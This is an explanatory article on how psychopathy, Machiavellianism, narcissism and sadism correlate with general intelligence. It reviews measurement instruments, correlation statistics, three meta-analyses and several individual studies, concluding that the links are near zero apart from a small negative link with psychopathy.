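# General Intelligence and Dark Personality Traits

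## Dark traits, intelligence and the correlation between them

Dark personality traits are stable differences in how readily people exploit, deceive or hurt others for their own ends. The best known are psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, which psychologists call the dark triad. General intelligence is the ability that people draw on in almost any mental test. Dark traits and intelligence both vary by degree across the whole population, so it makes sense to ask whether callous and manipulative people tend to be more or less intelligent than others.

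One might expect manipulative people to be intelligent, because keeping up a deception takes memory, planning and verbal skill. But one might also expect people to turn to manipulation when they lack the ability to get what they want otherwise. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle et al., 2013) called the first idea the "evil genius" hypothesis and the second the "compensatory" hypothesis, and found effects too small to support either. The evidence still roughly supports neither, though how much this settles depends on what the tests measure and what a correlation can show.

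### The traits

Psychopathy, which the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley first described systematically in 1941, combines coldness towards other people with a reckless way of living. Researchers usually split it into two factors with two facets each. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of psychopathy and moral decisions, lists the traits in each facet. Factor 1 covers the interpersonal facet (superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation) and the affective facet (no remorse, shallow emotion, no empathy, a refusal to accept responsibility). Factor 2 covers the lifestyle facet (boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, living off others, no realistic long-term goals) and the antisocial facet (poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, many kinds of crime, revoked parole).

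A single psychopathy score combines two factors, coldness and impulsiveness, though a person can have either without the other. This makes the score's correlation with intelligence hard to interpret, because there is no obvious reason why both factors should relate to intelligence in the same way.

The psychologists Scott Lilienfeld and Hal Arkowitz address two popular confusions in Scientific American's *What "Psychopath" Means*. They point out that most psychopaths are not violent, and that psychopathy differs from psychosis because psychopathic people rarely lose contact with reality.

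Machiavellianism combines a cynical, calculating outlook with a readiness to manipulate. In theory, it differs from psychopathy mainly in its time horizon, since Machiavellians plan ahead and protect their reputations while psychopaths take whatever is immediately available. Narcissism combines grandiosity, a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration. In *The Dark Triad of personality*, Paulhus and Williams (2002) tested whether the three were really one trait and coined the name for the trio. They concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct. All three were associated with low agreeableness (a weak tendency to get along with others), the only broad personality trait they had in common.

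Some researchers add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, to the dark triad and call the four traits the dark tetrad. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) supported this addition with two laboratory experiments. In the first, people who scored high on sadism volunteered more often to kill bugs. In the second, sadism and the dark triad traits all predicted unprovoked aggression when aggression was easy, but only the sadists would do extra work for the chance to hurt an innocent person.

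If the dark traits overlap, they presumably share a common core. In *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019) call this core the dark factor, or D. They define it as a general tendency to pursue one's own gain while ignoring, accepting or even enjoying the harm to others, along with beliefs that justify doing so, such as that one deserves more than other people or that the world is a competitive jungle. Each dark trait is then a particular form of D. A psychopathic person may hardly notice the harm, a Machiavellian notices and does not care, and a sadist finds it part of the reward. Scott Barry Kaufman explains in Scientific American's *The Dark Core of Personality* (2018) that ordinary self-interest, such as exercising for one's health, does not raise a person's D score, and that people high in D may well cooperate when it benefits them.

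### How psychologists measure them

In prisons and forensic hospitals, a trained rater assesses psychopathy by interviewing the person, reading their files and filling in the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). Almost everywhere else, people describe themselves on a questionnaire.

| Instrument | Trait | Format | What earns a high score | Usual subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCL-R | Psychopathy | A rater gives 0, 1 or 2 points on each of 20 items | Lack of remorse or guilt, for example | Prisoners and forensic patients |
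| Self-Report Psychopathy scale (SRP) | Psychopathy | Statements to rate from "disagree" to "agree" | Answering as clinically diagnosed psychopaths tend to answer | Students, general public |
| Mach-IV | Machiavellianism | 20 statements to rate | Agreeing that one should tell people what they want to hear | Students, general public |
| Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) | Narcissism | 40 pairs of statements, one to pick from each | Picking "special" over "no better or worse than most" | Students, general public |
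| Short Dark Triad (SD3) | All three | 27 statements to rate, nine per trait | Agreeing with "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" | Students, online panels |

The psychologist Richard Christie created the Mach-IV by taking statements from Machiavelli's books and checking that people differed reliably in how far they agreed with them. The Short Dark Triad condenses the longer scales, and its items are blunt. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, quote "It's true that I can be mean to others" for psychopathy and "I insist on getting the respect I deserve" for narcissism. Their sadism scale includes "Hurting people would be exciting".

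PCL-R totals run from 0 to 40, and researchers who want a group of "psychopaths" usually set the cut-off at 30. In *Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 4.2 percent of the offenders reached 30, while 15.2 percent reached 25. Lilienfeld and Arkowitz put the share of psychopaths among prison inmates in general at about 25 percent. Glib, charming offenders were uncommon in the young violent sample, which averaged less than 1 point out of 8 on the interpersonal facet and just over 3 out of 8 on the affective facet.

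The questionnaires depend on honest answers from people who, if the theory is right, lie easily. Anonymity helps, since respondents then gain nothing by looking good, but behaviour provides better evidence. Moshagen and colleagues had participants make choices that affected their own pay, and gave people in another sample the chance to escape a tedious task by cheating. Higher D scores went with selfish choices in the first sample and dishonesty in the second. The answers are therefore informative, although probably less so than a careful rater's assessment based on a criminal file. The questionnaires also measure inclination rather than skill, so someone who reports liking to use clever manipulation may be very bad at it.

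Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, notes that researchers use the PCL-R almost only with offenders and self-reports mostly outside prison. If the two kinds of study disagree, the cause could be the instrument or the people tested, and later statistical analysis cannot fully separate the two.

### Intelligence and the IQ scale

The modern idea of general intelligence rests on the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on all the others, however different the tests. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that John Carroll re-analysed more than 400 sets of test data and found the same pattern in every one. A single common factor, which Spearman named *g*, accounted for around 40 percent of the differences between people in a typical set of varied tests.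 The rest came from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, skill at the particular test, and luck on the day. Different test batteries rank people on *g* in nearly the same order. Nobody yet knows why the tests all correlate.

Below *g*, psychologists often distinguish fluid from crystallised ability. Fluid ability is the ability to solve new problems, such as finding the rule behind a series of abstract patterns, and it declines from young or middle adulthood. Crystallised ability is learned knowledge, such as vocabulary, and is much better preserved with age. Studies of dark traits commonly report verbal and non-verbal scores, which correspond only loosely to crystallised and fluid ability.

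An IQ score places a person relative to others. Test makers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. On this scale, 68 percent of people score between 85 and 115, and 95 percent score between 70 and 130, according to Macmillan's *The Normal Curve of Distribution of IQ Scores*.

Research on this subject should measure intelligence with a test rather than self-ratings. Paulhus and Williams collected both from their students, and narcissistic students tended to rate their intelligence higher than their test results warranted.

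### Reading a correlation

The correlation coefficient, *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship, on a scale from −1 to 1. To compute it, researchers convert each score to the number of standard deviations it falls above or below the group's average. They then multiply each person's two converted scores and average the products. If people who score high on one measure usually score high on the other, most of the products are positive and *r* is positive.

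Squaring *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. Horsten and colleagues, for example, estimated D once from 16 dark traits and once from the dark triad alone, and the two estimates correlated at .85. Squaring .85 gives about .72, so the triad is a decent stand-in for the whole dark core, but it does not account for a little over a quarter of the variation.

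For intelligence there is a more tangible conversion. The best straight-line prediction of a person's IQ from a trait score is

expected IQ = 100 + 15 × *r* × (standard deviations above average on the trait)

so 15 times *r* is the expected IQ difference between two people who are one standard deviation apart on the trait. Paulhus and Williams gave 245 students a timed 50-question IQ test and found correlations of .15 with narcissism, .05 with psychopathy and .04 with Machiavellianism. These convert to 2.25, 0.75 and 0.6 IQ points. (The conversion assumes that IQs spread as widely as they do in the general population. Students usually vary less, which would make the true differences among them a bit smaller.)

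Even the largest of these correlations, .15, is small and accounts for about 2 percent of the variation in IQ. Among people with the same narcissism score, IQs would have a standard deviation of 14.8 instead of 15. If two people were one standard deviation apart in narcissism, the more narcissistic one would have the higher IQ about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no correlation.

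Even a small correlation can matter across a whole population. Deary and colleagues put the correlation between childhood intelligence and later mortality at only .15 to .2, which corresponds to a 20 to 25 percent lower risk of death for each additional 15 points of IQ. Intelligence at 11 has correlated as highly as .8 with national examination results at 16, and the dark traits correlated with one another at between .25 and .50 in Paulhus and Williams's sample. By comparison, a correlation of .05 is useless for judging an individual and would matter little even for a large group.

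A correlation also does not establish cause, and it can fail to detect a curved relationship. If people at both extremes of a trait were more intelligent than those in the middle, *r* could be zero.

### Pooling many studies

A sample of 245 students gives an imprecise estimate of a correlation. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, calculated so that if they repeated the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. For the students' narcissism correlation of .15, the interval runs from roughly .03 to .27, or from less than half an IQ point to about four. For psychopathy, it runs from about −.08 to .17, which is compatible with psychopathic students being slightly less intelligent, slightly more intelligent or no different.

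A meta-analysis narrows the range by combining many studies. The researcher searches the literature under fixed rules, extracts a correlation from each study that qualifies, and averages them, giving more weight to more precise estimates, which mostly come from larger studies. In Michels's meta-analysis, a full-text search returned 9,636 publications, too many to assess, so Michels screened the 1,446 that matched on title, keywords or abstract. Michels then checked a random sample of 600 of the remainder for missed studies and found three relevant ones. The final set of 143 studies provided 192 correlations for psychopathy but only 15 each for Machiavellianism and narcissism.

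Michels chose the method for each trait by the number of studies available. A random-effects analysis allows the true correlation to differ between settings and estimates its average across them. Estimating how much it differs requires a fair number of studies, and Michels judged fewer than 30 to be too few. Michels therefore used random effects for psychopathy and a simpler fixed-effect average for the other two traits. The fixed-effect results strictly apply only to the studies included.

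Any meta-analysis may also suffer from publication bias if researchers don't publish disappointing results, but the risk is probably smaller here than usual. Michels points out that hardly any of the studies set out to test the link between dark traits and intelligence. Most authors reported the correlation in passing, so they had little reason to leave it out if it was zero.

Besides an average, a meta-analysis provides a measure of heterogeneity, the extent to which the studies disagree by more than chance would produce. The standard measure is *I*², which is calculated from *Q*, the sum of the squared distances between the studies' results and the pooled average, again with more weight for precise studies. If 20 studies all estimated the same true correlation and differed only by chance, *Q* would be about 19, one less than the number of studies. If *Q* were 38 instead, half of it would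 be in excess of what chance predicts, so *I*² would be 50 percent. An *I*² near zero means that the average describes all the studies about equally well. A high *I*² means that there are real differences between the studies, though not necessarily large ones, because very large studies can detect trivial differences.

Michels found substantial heterogeneity in the correlations for psychopathy. Most of it remained unexplained after accounting for the share of women in each sample, average age, country, type of subject and choice of test. The average correlation may therefore be quite wrong for some groups of people, and those groups cannot be identified from the existing studies.

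## How strongly each dark trait correlates with intelligence

Three meta-analyses have pooled the correlations between dark traits and intelligence, and all their overall averages are within .1 of zero. People high in psychopathy score very slightly lower than others on intelligence tests. People high in Machiavellianism or narcissism score about the same as everyone else, although there is much less evidence on these two traits.

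### The case for each prediction

The "evil genius" hypothesis predicts that more intelligent people tend to be more exploitative. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad–Intelligence Connection*, O'Boyle and colleagues trace the idea to the social success that some people with dark traits enjoy. Machiavellians often seem charming and astute at first. Narcissists' confidence and energy help them compete for leadership, and people with dark traits do well in short-term sexual relationships. Paulhus and Williams had suggested that intelligence might help because treating people badly ruins relationships, and a clever person may be able to limit the damage. Michels adds a possible explanation for narcissism alone, which is that intelligent people become narcissistic because they keep succeeding.

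The "compensatory" hypothesis predicts that the dark traits correlate negatively with intelligence because people use manipulation to make up for a lack of ability. The traits may even have evolved for this purpose. O'Boyle and colleagues cite several findings consistent with the hypothesis. Offenders and delinquents tend to score lower on intelligence tests and higher on the dark traits. All three traits are associated with theft, withdrawal and abuse of colleagues at work. Psychopathy is also associated with impulsivity and poor self-control, which suggests that psychopathic people have trouble thinking through the consequences of their actions.

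Neither argument is very strong. A person can be charming, confident, or fond of manipulation without being especially intelligent. The evidence for compensation is mostly about crime and impulsivity. If impulsive people do worse on intelligence tests, psychopathy will correlate negatively with intelligence even if nobody is compensating. A small negative correlation would therefore do little to confirm the compensatory hypothesis, while a correlation near zero would count against both hypotheses.

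### The 2013 review

O'Boyle and colleagues searched six databases up to October 2012, using keywords in English, German, French and Spanish, and asked other researchers for unpublished results. They wanted to study dark traits among ordinary people, so they excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children. That left 48 samples with 10,313 people, nearly all in the United States or Canada. The most common intelligence test was the Wonderlic, a short timed test popular with employers. Six studies used American university admissions tests instead, which correlate with intelligence tests at about .82. Removing those six studies did not change the results.

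The average correlations for the three traits ranged from .03 to −.05, and none differed significantly from zero. Two people one standard deviation apart on a trait would differ by less than one IQ point on average. Of the 48 individual correlations, 35 were within .10 of zero, so the small averages are not the result of strong positive and strong negative correlations cancelling out.

The studies' results still varied more than chance would explain, so O'Boyle and colleagues tested whether the correlations depended on the type of sample. For Machiavellianism, the average correlation was .079 among students and −.043 among other adults. A student one standard deviation above average in Machiavellianism would be expected to score about 1.2 IQ points above the mean, and a non-student about 0.6 points below it. The correlations for Machiavellianism and narcissism were also stronger in younger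 samples. O'Boyle and colleagues warn that these comparisons rest on few studies and need replication. Even if the student result holds up, it accounts for only 0.6 percent of the variation in IQ.

### The two larger reviews

Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems*, criticise the decision to leave out prisoners and patients. They point out that the concept of psychopathy is much older than the dark triad, and that the best-known measure of psychopathy, the PCL, was designed for prisoners. A review without prisoners therefore leaves out the people in whom psychologists have studied psychopathy most. Their own review included samples of any age from prisons, clinics and the general population, provided that the study used a standardised intelligence test. It did not cover Machiavellianism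 or narcissism.

Michels covered all three traits and also accepted offenders, but was stricter about measurement. Both the personality measure and the intelligence test had to have a reliability of at least .60. Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect consistency. If a study used several psychopathy measures, Michels took the PCL result. Many studies reported more than one correlation for the same people, such as one for a vocabulary test and another for a puzzle test. For the overall averages, Michels kept one correlation per sample, preferring the one for general intelligence, which reduced the number for psychopathy from 192 to 152.

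| Trait | Review | Average correlation (95% interval) | Correlations pooled | People | IQ points per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues | −.07 (−.10 to −.04) | 105 | 27,094 | −1.1 |
| Psychopathy | Michels | −.075 (−.100 to −.050) | 152 | 34,253 | −1.1 |
| Machiavellianism | Michels | .024 (−.022 to .069) | 15 | 1,901 | +0.4 |
| Narcissism | Michels | .025 (−.013 to .063) | 13 | 2,634 | +0.4 |

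The total of 27,094 people comes from *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems* (Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell, 2018), an earlier draft with the same 105 correlations and the same average.

### Psychopathy: about one IQ point

The two estimates for psychopathy are nearly identical, and both are clearly below zero but tiny. Psychopathy accounts for about half a percent of the variation in IQ. If two people were one standard deviation apart in psychopathy, the less psychopathic one would have the higher IQ about 52 percent of the time.

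High intelligence is therefore only a little less common among psychopaths than in the general population. About 2.3 percent of the population has an IQ above 130. Among people two standard deviations above average in psychopathy, the figure would be about 1.6 percent, if both traits follow a bell curve and are linearly related.

Neither review found a verbal advantage among psychopathic people, although verbal ability ought to be the most useful kind of intelligence for lying and charming. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that psychopathy had an average correlation of −.12 with verbal tests and −.05 with non-verbal ones. When they put both kinds of test into one statistical model, verbal tests accounted for nearly all of the association with psychopathy, but the two together explained only about 1 percent of the variation in psychopathy. Michels found no meaningful difference between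 general, verbal and non-verbal tests for any of the three traits, so it remains unsettled whether the verbal disadvantage is really larger than the non-verbal one.

The correlation also varied between studies by more than chance would explain (*I*² = 83 percent), and Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues tested ten possible explanations. Testing that many makes a false positive more likely, so they set a stricter threshold than usual, and only sex passed it. The average correlation was −.19 in 14 all-female samples, or almost 3 IQ points, and −.03 in 51 all-male samples, which is indistinguishable from zero. They had not expected this difference and describe their interpretation of it as highly speculative. Results also varied considerably among the female samples. Still, O'Boyle and colleagues had also found weaker correlations for psychopathy in samples with more men. If the difference is real,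 the best estimate for men, who are the usual subject of the stereotype, is little or no relationship.

However, almost all of these studies measured psychopathy and intelligence at about the same time. Psychopathic people may miss more school through truancy, suspension or prison, and so lose some of the boost education gives to test scores. *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits* (Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues, 2020) could partly address this problem because it used data on 411 boys from a working-class area of London, whom researchers had tested at age 8 with non-verbal puzzles and a vocabulary test. Forty years later, 292 of them had complete data, including a rating on a 12-item version of the PCL.

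Boys with lower intelligence scores at 8 tended to have higher psychopathy ratings at 48. For the total rating and its impulsive, antisocial half, the standardised coefficients ranged from −.17 to −.26, or roughly 2.5 to 4 IQ points, and adjusting for the father's occupation made little difference. Because intelligence was measured at 8, schooling lost later through expulsion or prison cannot explain the association in this sample. The association is oddly large for an all-male sample, given the meta-analytic average of −.03, but with 292 people, each coefficient is uncertain by about .11 in either direction.

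To check for publication bias, reviewers plot each study's correlation against its precision. Small studies scatter widely around the average, and if researchers had left unwelcome results unpublished, one side of the scatter would be noticeably emptier. Neither Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues nor Michels found this imbalance for psychopathy. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also included 13 unpublished correlations, which averaged −.02, compared with −.07 for the published ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it points towards an even weaker correlation.

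Michels also calculated a "fail-safe N", the number of unseen studies that found no correlation needed to make the average correlation non-significant. This number was high for psychopathy, but zero for Machiavellianism and narcissism because their overall correlations with general intelligence were already non-significant.

The negative correlation between psychopathy and intelligence gives little support to the compensatory hypothesis. The difference is only one IQ point, so almost all psychopathic people have no intellectual shortfall to compensate for. The shortfall is also mainly associated with the impulsive and antisocial side of psychopathy, rather than with charm and manipulation.

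### Machiavellianism and narcissism: far less evidence

Michels's estimates for Machiavellianism and narcissism are slightly positive, but both intervals include zero. Both are also based on far fewer people than the psychopathy estimate, which has 18 times as many people as the one for Machiavellianism and 13 times as many as the one for narcissism. The average Machiavellianism sample had only about 127 people.

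For each standard deviation, the interval for Machiavellianism runs from 0.3 IQ points below average to 1 point above, and the interval for narcissism runs from 0.2 below to 0.9 above. These intervals are narrow, but they come from the fixed-effect method and so apply only to the studies included. Those studies used a limited range of questionnaires, so Michels could not examine parts of the two traits separately.

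The data rule out a strong general tendency for Machiavellian people to be more intelligent. Fifteen studies would have been plenty to reveal a correlation of .3, for example. A correlation of .1 or .15 in one kind of group, such as university students, could easily be consistent with these averages. Psychologists know much less about how intelligence relates to Machiavellianism than about how it relates to psychopathy, even though the evil genius of fiction, who makes elaborate long-term plans, is more like a Machiavellian than an impulsive psychopath.

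### Why the reviews reach different verdicts

O'Boyle and colleagues concluded that psychopathy and intelligence are unrelated, whereas the two later reviews found a small negative relationship. The results are closer than these conclusions suggest, because the average correlation for psychopathy in the 2013 review was also slightly negative, within .05 of zero. That review covered around 10,000 people spread over three traits, too few to distinguish so small a correlation from zero. The later reviews could do so because they had around 30,000 people for psychopathy alone.

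Leaving prisoners out of the 2013 review seems to have made little difference. When Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues split their data by where researchers had recruited participants, the average correlation was −.08 in prisons and similar institutions, −.06 in the general population and −.04 in clinics. It was −.08 for versions of the PCL and −.05 for other psychopathy measures. None of these differences was statistically significant. The objection to the review was reasonable in principle, but including prisoners would have changed its result by only a fraction of an IQ point.

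The handling of group comparisons could have had a bigger effect. Many studies of offenders report the average IQs of a "psychopathic" group and a "non-psychopathic" group instead of a correlation, so the reviewer has to convert the difference into one. If the researchers dropped everyone with a middling psychopathy score, the converted correlation is too large because it compares only the extremes. If they instead split the sample at its own midpoint, someone classed as a psychopath in one study might be classed as a non-psychopath in another.

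Michels criticised a 2017 draft of the review by Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues for pooling comparisons that were too different. Michels generally accepted a comparison only if the psychopathic group scored at least 30 on the PCL-R and the other group either fell below a cut-off of 20 or averaged less than 16. This and similar requirements eliminated 75 studies.

As a check, Michels analysed some of the rejected comparisons separately. In 32 of them, with 1,574 people, the average correlation with general intelligence was −.20, much more negative than in the main analysis. But these studies were small, and including them would have brought the overall average for general intelligence only to −.09, or 1.3 IQ points. The choice of rules therefore makes little difference to the average and doesn't change the conclusion.

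The two larger reviews share some of their data, because Michels searched the reference lists of both earlier meta-analyses for additional studies. Their agreement is therefore not quite independent confirmation. It mainly shows that the result holds under different rules for selecting studies.

### Single studies that depart from the average

Kowalski and colleagues (2018) thought earlier research might have missed a link between Machiavellianism and intelligence because most studies had measured crystallised intelligence, or learned knowledge. They argued that fluid intelligence was more relevant because the theory of Machiavellianism is about strategic reasoning. In their study of 128 Polish high school students, as reported by PsyPost, more Machiavellian students tended to have higher fluid intelligence, while narcissism and psychopathy showed no significant relationship with it.

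This finding is weak evidence. In a sample of 128, a correlation has to reach about .17 to be significant, so even a significant result that is mostly luck will look fairly large. The students also had above-average IQs, and Kowalski urged caution about the finding. Michels found no meaningful difference between verbal and non-verbal tests, which counts against the proposed explanation, although such a difference would be hard to see with so few studies of Machiavellianism. O'Boyle and colleagues also found a positive, though much smaller, correlation for Machiavellianism among students, which counts in its favour.

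In the PsyPost report, Kowalski also raised the possibility that psychopathic people might score lower because they put less thought and effort into the test. This concern applies to the whole literature. An average deficit of one IQ point is small enough that slight boredom or carelessness could account for all of it.

A larger sample gave quite different results. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?*, report data from 701 people for the organisation Clearer Thinking. IQ correlated at −.20 with narcissism, −.24 with sadism and −.02 with Machiavellianism. The first two correspond to 3 and 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation. (Their version of the dark triad has sadism in place of psychopathy.)

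Chance is unlikely to explain the narcissism result. With 701 people, the 95 percent interval runs from about −.27 to −.13, well below Michels's average of .025. Something about the people, the questionnaire or the IQ test must differ from the earlier studies, but Erceg and colleagues say they do not know what. The sadism result is harder to put in context because none of the three meta-analyses covers sadism. It suggests that people who enjoy cruelty are somewhat less intelligent than average, but the evidence is weak because it comes from a single sample whose narcissism result differs from earlier findings.

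*Personality and good business judgement* (Furnham and Sherman, 2025) analysed 2,342 working adults, about two thirds of them managers or executives. They took a 24-item test of reasoning about business problems, which correlates at .65 with a well-known non-verbal intelligence test. They also filled in a questionnaire with 11 "dark-side" scales, designed to identify traits that derail careers.

The scale closest to narcissism correlated with reasoning at −.08, and the scale closest to antisocial personality, the nearest equivalent to psychopathy, at −.01. The strongest correlations were with passive-aggressive resistance (−.15), suspicion of others (−.13) and perfectionism (−.13), which have little to do with exploiting people. The label "dark" fits the questionnaire poorly, since it covers many unhelpful traits that are not callous or manipulative. Participants took the tests for job selection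 or career development, so they had some reason to hide their faults.

The correlation between narcissism and intelligence was .15 among Paulhus and Williams's students, −.08 among these managers and −.20 in the Clearer Thinking sample. Age may partly explain the differences. The managers were 42 on average, and O'Boyle and colleagues had found that the correlation was stronger in younger samples. But the studies also used different questionnaires and ability tests, so comparing them cannot show that age is responsible.

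## Which parts of psychopathy go with lower intelligence

The average deficit of about one IQ point is based on total psychopathy scores, which combine charm, coldness, impulsiveness and criminal history. If charm goes with higher intelligence and the other parts with lower, the total could show almost no relationship with intelligence.

### How opposite relations cancel out

For two parts of a scale with equally wide spreads, the correlation between their sum and IQ is

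*r* of the sum = (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / √(2 + 2*r*₁₂)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the parts' own correlations with IQ and *r*₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose that charm correlates with IQ at .14, callousness correlates with IQ at −.16, and the two correlate with each other at .5. The sum then correlates with IQ at −.02 / 1.73, or about −.01. A researcher who had only the sum would find nothing, although each part is worth more than two IQ points per standard deviation.

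The .5 is made up, but the other two numbers are the averages Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found for the interpersonal and affective facets, which together form Factor 1. They found an average of .01 for Factor 1 as a whole.

| Part of psychopathy | Full IQ tests (95% interval) | Correlations pooled | Verbal tests | Non-verbal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | .01 (−.03 to .04) | 73 | −.04 | −.03 |
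| Interpersonal facet | .14 (.00 to .28) | 11 | −.03 | .05 |
| Affective facet | −.16 (−.27 to −.05) | 12 | −.18 | −.12 |
| Factor 2 | −.09 (−.12 to −.06) | 59 | −.16 | −.09 |
| Lifestyle facet | −.05 (−.17 to .06) | 11 | −.19 | −.17 |
| Antisocial facet | −.12 (−.33 to .10) | 6 | −.18 | −.20 |

Michels also found a small negative correlation between intelligence and Factor 2, which covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Unlike the other review, Michels found no relationship between intelligence and the interpersonal facet, which includes charm.

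The correlations for the facets are much less certain than those for the two factors, because few studies report facets separately. Some are also inconsistent with each other. A full IQ test combines verbal and non-verbal problems, so its correlation with a facet should be close to the correlations for the two kinds of problem. But for the lifestyle facet, the correlation is −.05 for full IQ tests, compared with −.19 and −.17 for the two kinds of problem. The most likely reason is that the averages come from different sets of studies.

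### Charm and boldness

The interpersonal facet, the charming and manipulative part of psychopathy, is the only one with a clearly positive average correlation. A correlation of .14 means that a person one standard deviation above average on this facet has an expected IQ of about 102. This is the most favourable result in either review for the "evil genius" hypothesis, but it is weak, and its confidence interval reaches down to zero. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues also made twelve such comparisons, one for each facet and type of test, which made it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about .004, and the interpersonal facet's was .044.

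The higher overall score is also hard to explain, because people high on the interpersonal facet did no better on verbal tests and hardly better on non-verbal ones. Kavish and colleagues predicted a positive correlation in their London sample but found no association between any childhood intelligence score and the interpersonal facet at age 48.

*Psychopathy: Relations With Three Conceptions of Intelligence* (Watts, Salekin and colleagues, 2016) summarises the earlier, smaller studies that led to the idea that the facets correlate with intelligence in opposite directions. Salekin and colleagues (2004) gave detained children and adolescents several tests of verbal intelligence, along with a test based on Robert Sternberg's theory that analytical, creative and practical intelligence are distinct. Young people with more interpersonal traits did modestly better on the verbal tests. Affective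 traits had negative or negligible correlations, depending on the test. Total psychopathy correlated at .16 with the combined Sternberg score, which was not significant. A correlation of that size becomes significant at around 150 people, so the sample must have been smaller.

Vitacco and colleagues (2008) found no significant relationship between IQ and total psychopathy in adult jail inmates. But when they modelled the four facets separately, intelligence had an extremely strong positive relationship with the interpersonal facet, a moderate positive one with the antisocial facet, and negative ones with the affective and lifestyle facets.

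Relationships this strong deserve some suspicion, because including several overlapping traits in one model can exaggerate the contrast between them. Each coefficient describes people who differ on one trait but are equal on the others. With the correlations in the earlier example (.14, −.16 and .5), a model containing both facets would give coefficients of .29 for charm and −.31 for callousness, about twice the simple correlations. The coefficient for charm then describes people who are charming and manipulative but less callous than such people usually are, a fairly unusual group that is not typically psychopathic.

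Some questionnaires also measure boldness, or fearless dominance, which combines social confidence, calmness under stress and a taste for danger. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found that it had an average correlation of .15 with full IQ tests across six samples (interval .05 to .24). Its correlations with verbal and non-verbal tests were only about .05, and neither was significant.

Researchers disagree about whether boldness is part of psychopathy. It is partly a sign of good psychological health, and a bold person may have no wish to exploit anyone. Counting it as psychopathy makes psychopathic people look slightly more intelligent, but does not show that manipulative or callous people are. It also affects the Factor 1 average of .01, because Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues included boldness scales in Factor 1, along with scales of meanness and coldheartedness.

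The model that includes boldness has two other parts, meanness and disinhibition. Meanness is of more interest here because it is close to callousness, but the review pooled it with disinhibition and a scale of impulsive antisocial behaviour, on the grounds that meanness and disinhibition could not be separated in recent research on these questionnaires. The pooled correlation was −.06, and there is no figure for meanness alone.

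### Impulsivity and crime

The correlation of −.09 for Factor 2 is the most dependable number in the table. It is based on 59 correlations, has a narrow interval, and fits other research that links lower test scores to crime, impulsivity and aggression. It corresponds to an IQ 1.4 points lower for each standard deviation higher on Factor 2.

Vitacco and colleagues suggested that lower intelligence makes it harder to inhibit impulses, and that poor inhibition then leads to antisocial conduct. The deficit would then belong mainly to the lifestyle facet, with crime as a consequence. Their results from jail inmates fit this account, since intelligence was negatively related to the lifestyle facet but not to the antisocial one. In the table's averages, however, neither facet is clearly more strongly related to lower intelligence.

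Clinicians diagnose antisocial personality disorder and its childhood precursor, conduct disorder, mainly from behaviour such as aggression, theft and breaking rules. Most people with antisocial personality disorder do not score high enough on a psychopathy measure to count as psychopaths. If bad behaviour explains why psychopathy correlates negatively with intelligence, these diagnoses should correlate more negatively with intelligence than psychopathy does. Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found an average correlation of −.13 for antisocial personality disorder and about the same for conduct disorder, compared with −.07 for psychopathy. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant.

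### Whether callousness plays a part

Both reviews tentatively attribute the negative average correlation to impulsive and criminal behaviour. Factor 2 is negatively related to intelligence and Factor 1 is not, so cold, remorseless people seem to be no less intelligent than others unless they are also reckless.

The facet results contradict this. The affective facet, which covers callousness, has the most negative average correlation with full IQ tests of any part of psychopathy, and it is the only one of the four facets whose interval excludes zero on all three kinds of test. Its p-value of .003 would also survive the correction that the interpersonal facet fails. Factor 1 is near zero because it averages callousness with charm, so its lack of correlation cannot show that callousness is unrelated to intelligence.

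Other samples point the same way:

- In the London study, Kavish and colleagues found that lower intelligence at 8 went with higher scores on both the affective and antisocial facets at 48, on every intelligence measure. The coefficients for the two facets ranged from −.17 to −.27.
- Among the 269 young violent offenders described earlier, the affective facet had a small negative association with intelligence.
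- DeLisi and colleagues (2010) analysed 840 psychiatric patients from the MacArthur Violence Risk Assessment Study, an American project on violence after discharge from hospital. Patients with lower verbal intelligence had higher ratings on eight of the 12 items in the short PCL. Only six of the 12 items concern impulsive and antisocial behaviour, so at least two of the eight must concern charm or callousness.

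DeLisi and colleagues also measured impulsivity with a separate questionnaire, which allows a rough test. Total psychopathy correlated with verbal IQ at −.25, nearly 4 IQ points per standard deviation. From the correlations they published, one can calculate that holding all three impulsivity scales constant would only reduce this to −.22. Holding social class constant would reduce it to −.17. Self-reported impulsivity therefore explains very little of the verbal deficit in this sample, and social background explains rather more. (This does not rule out an effect of criminal behaviour, or of impulsivity that patients failed to report.)

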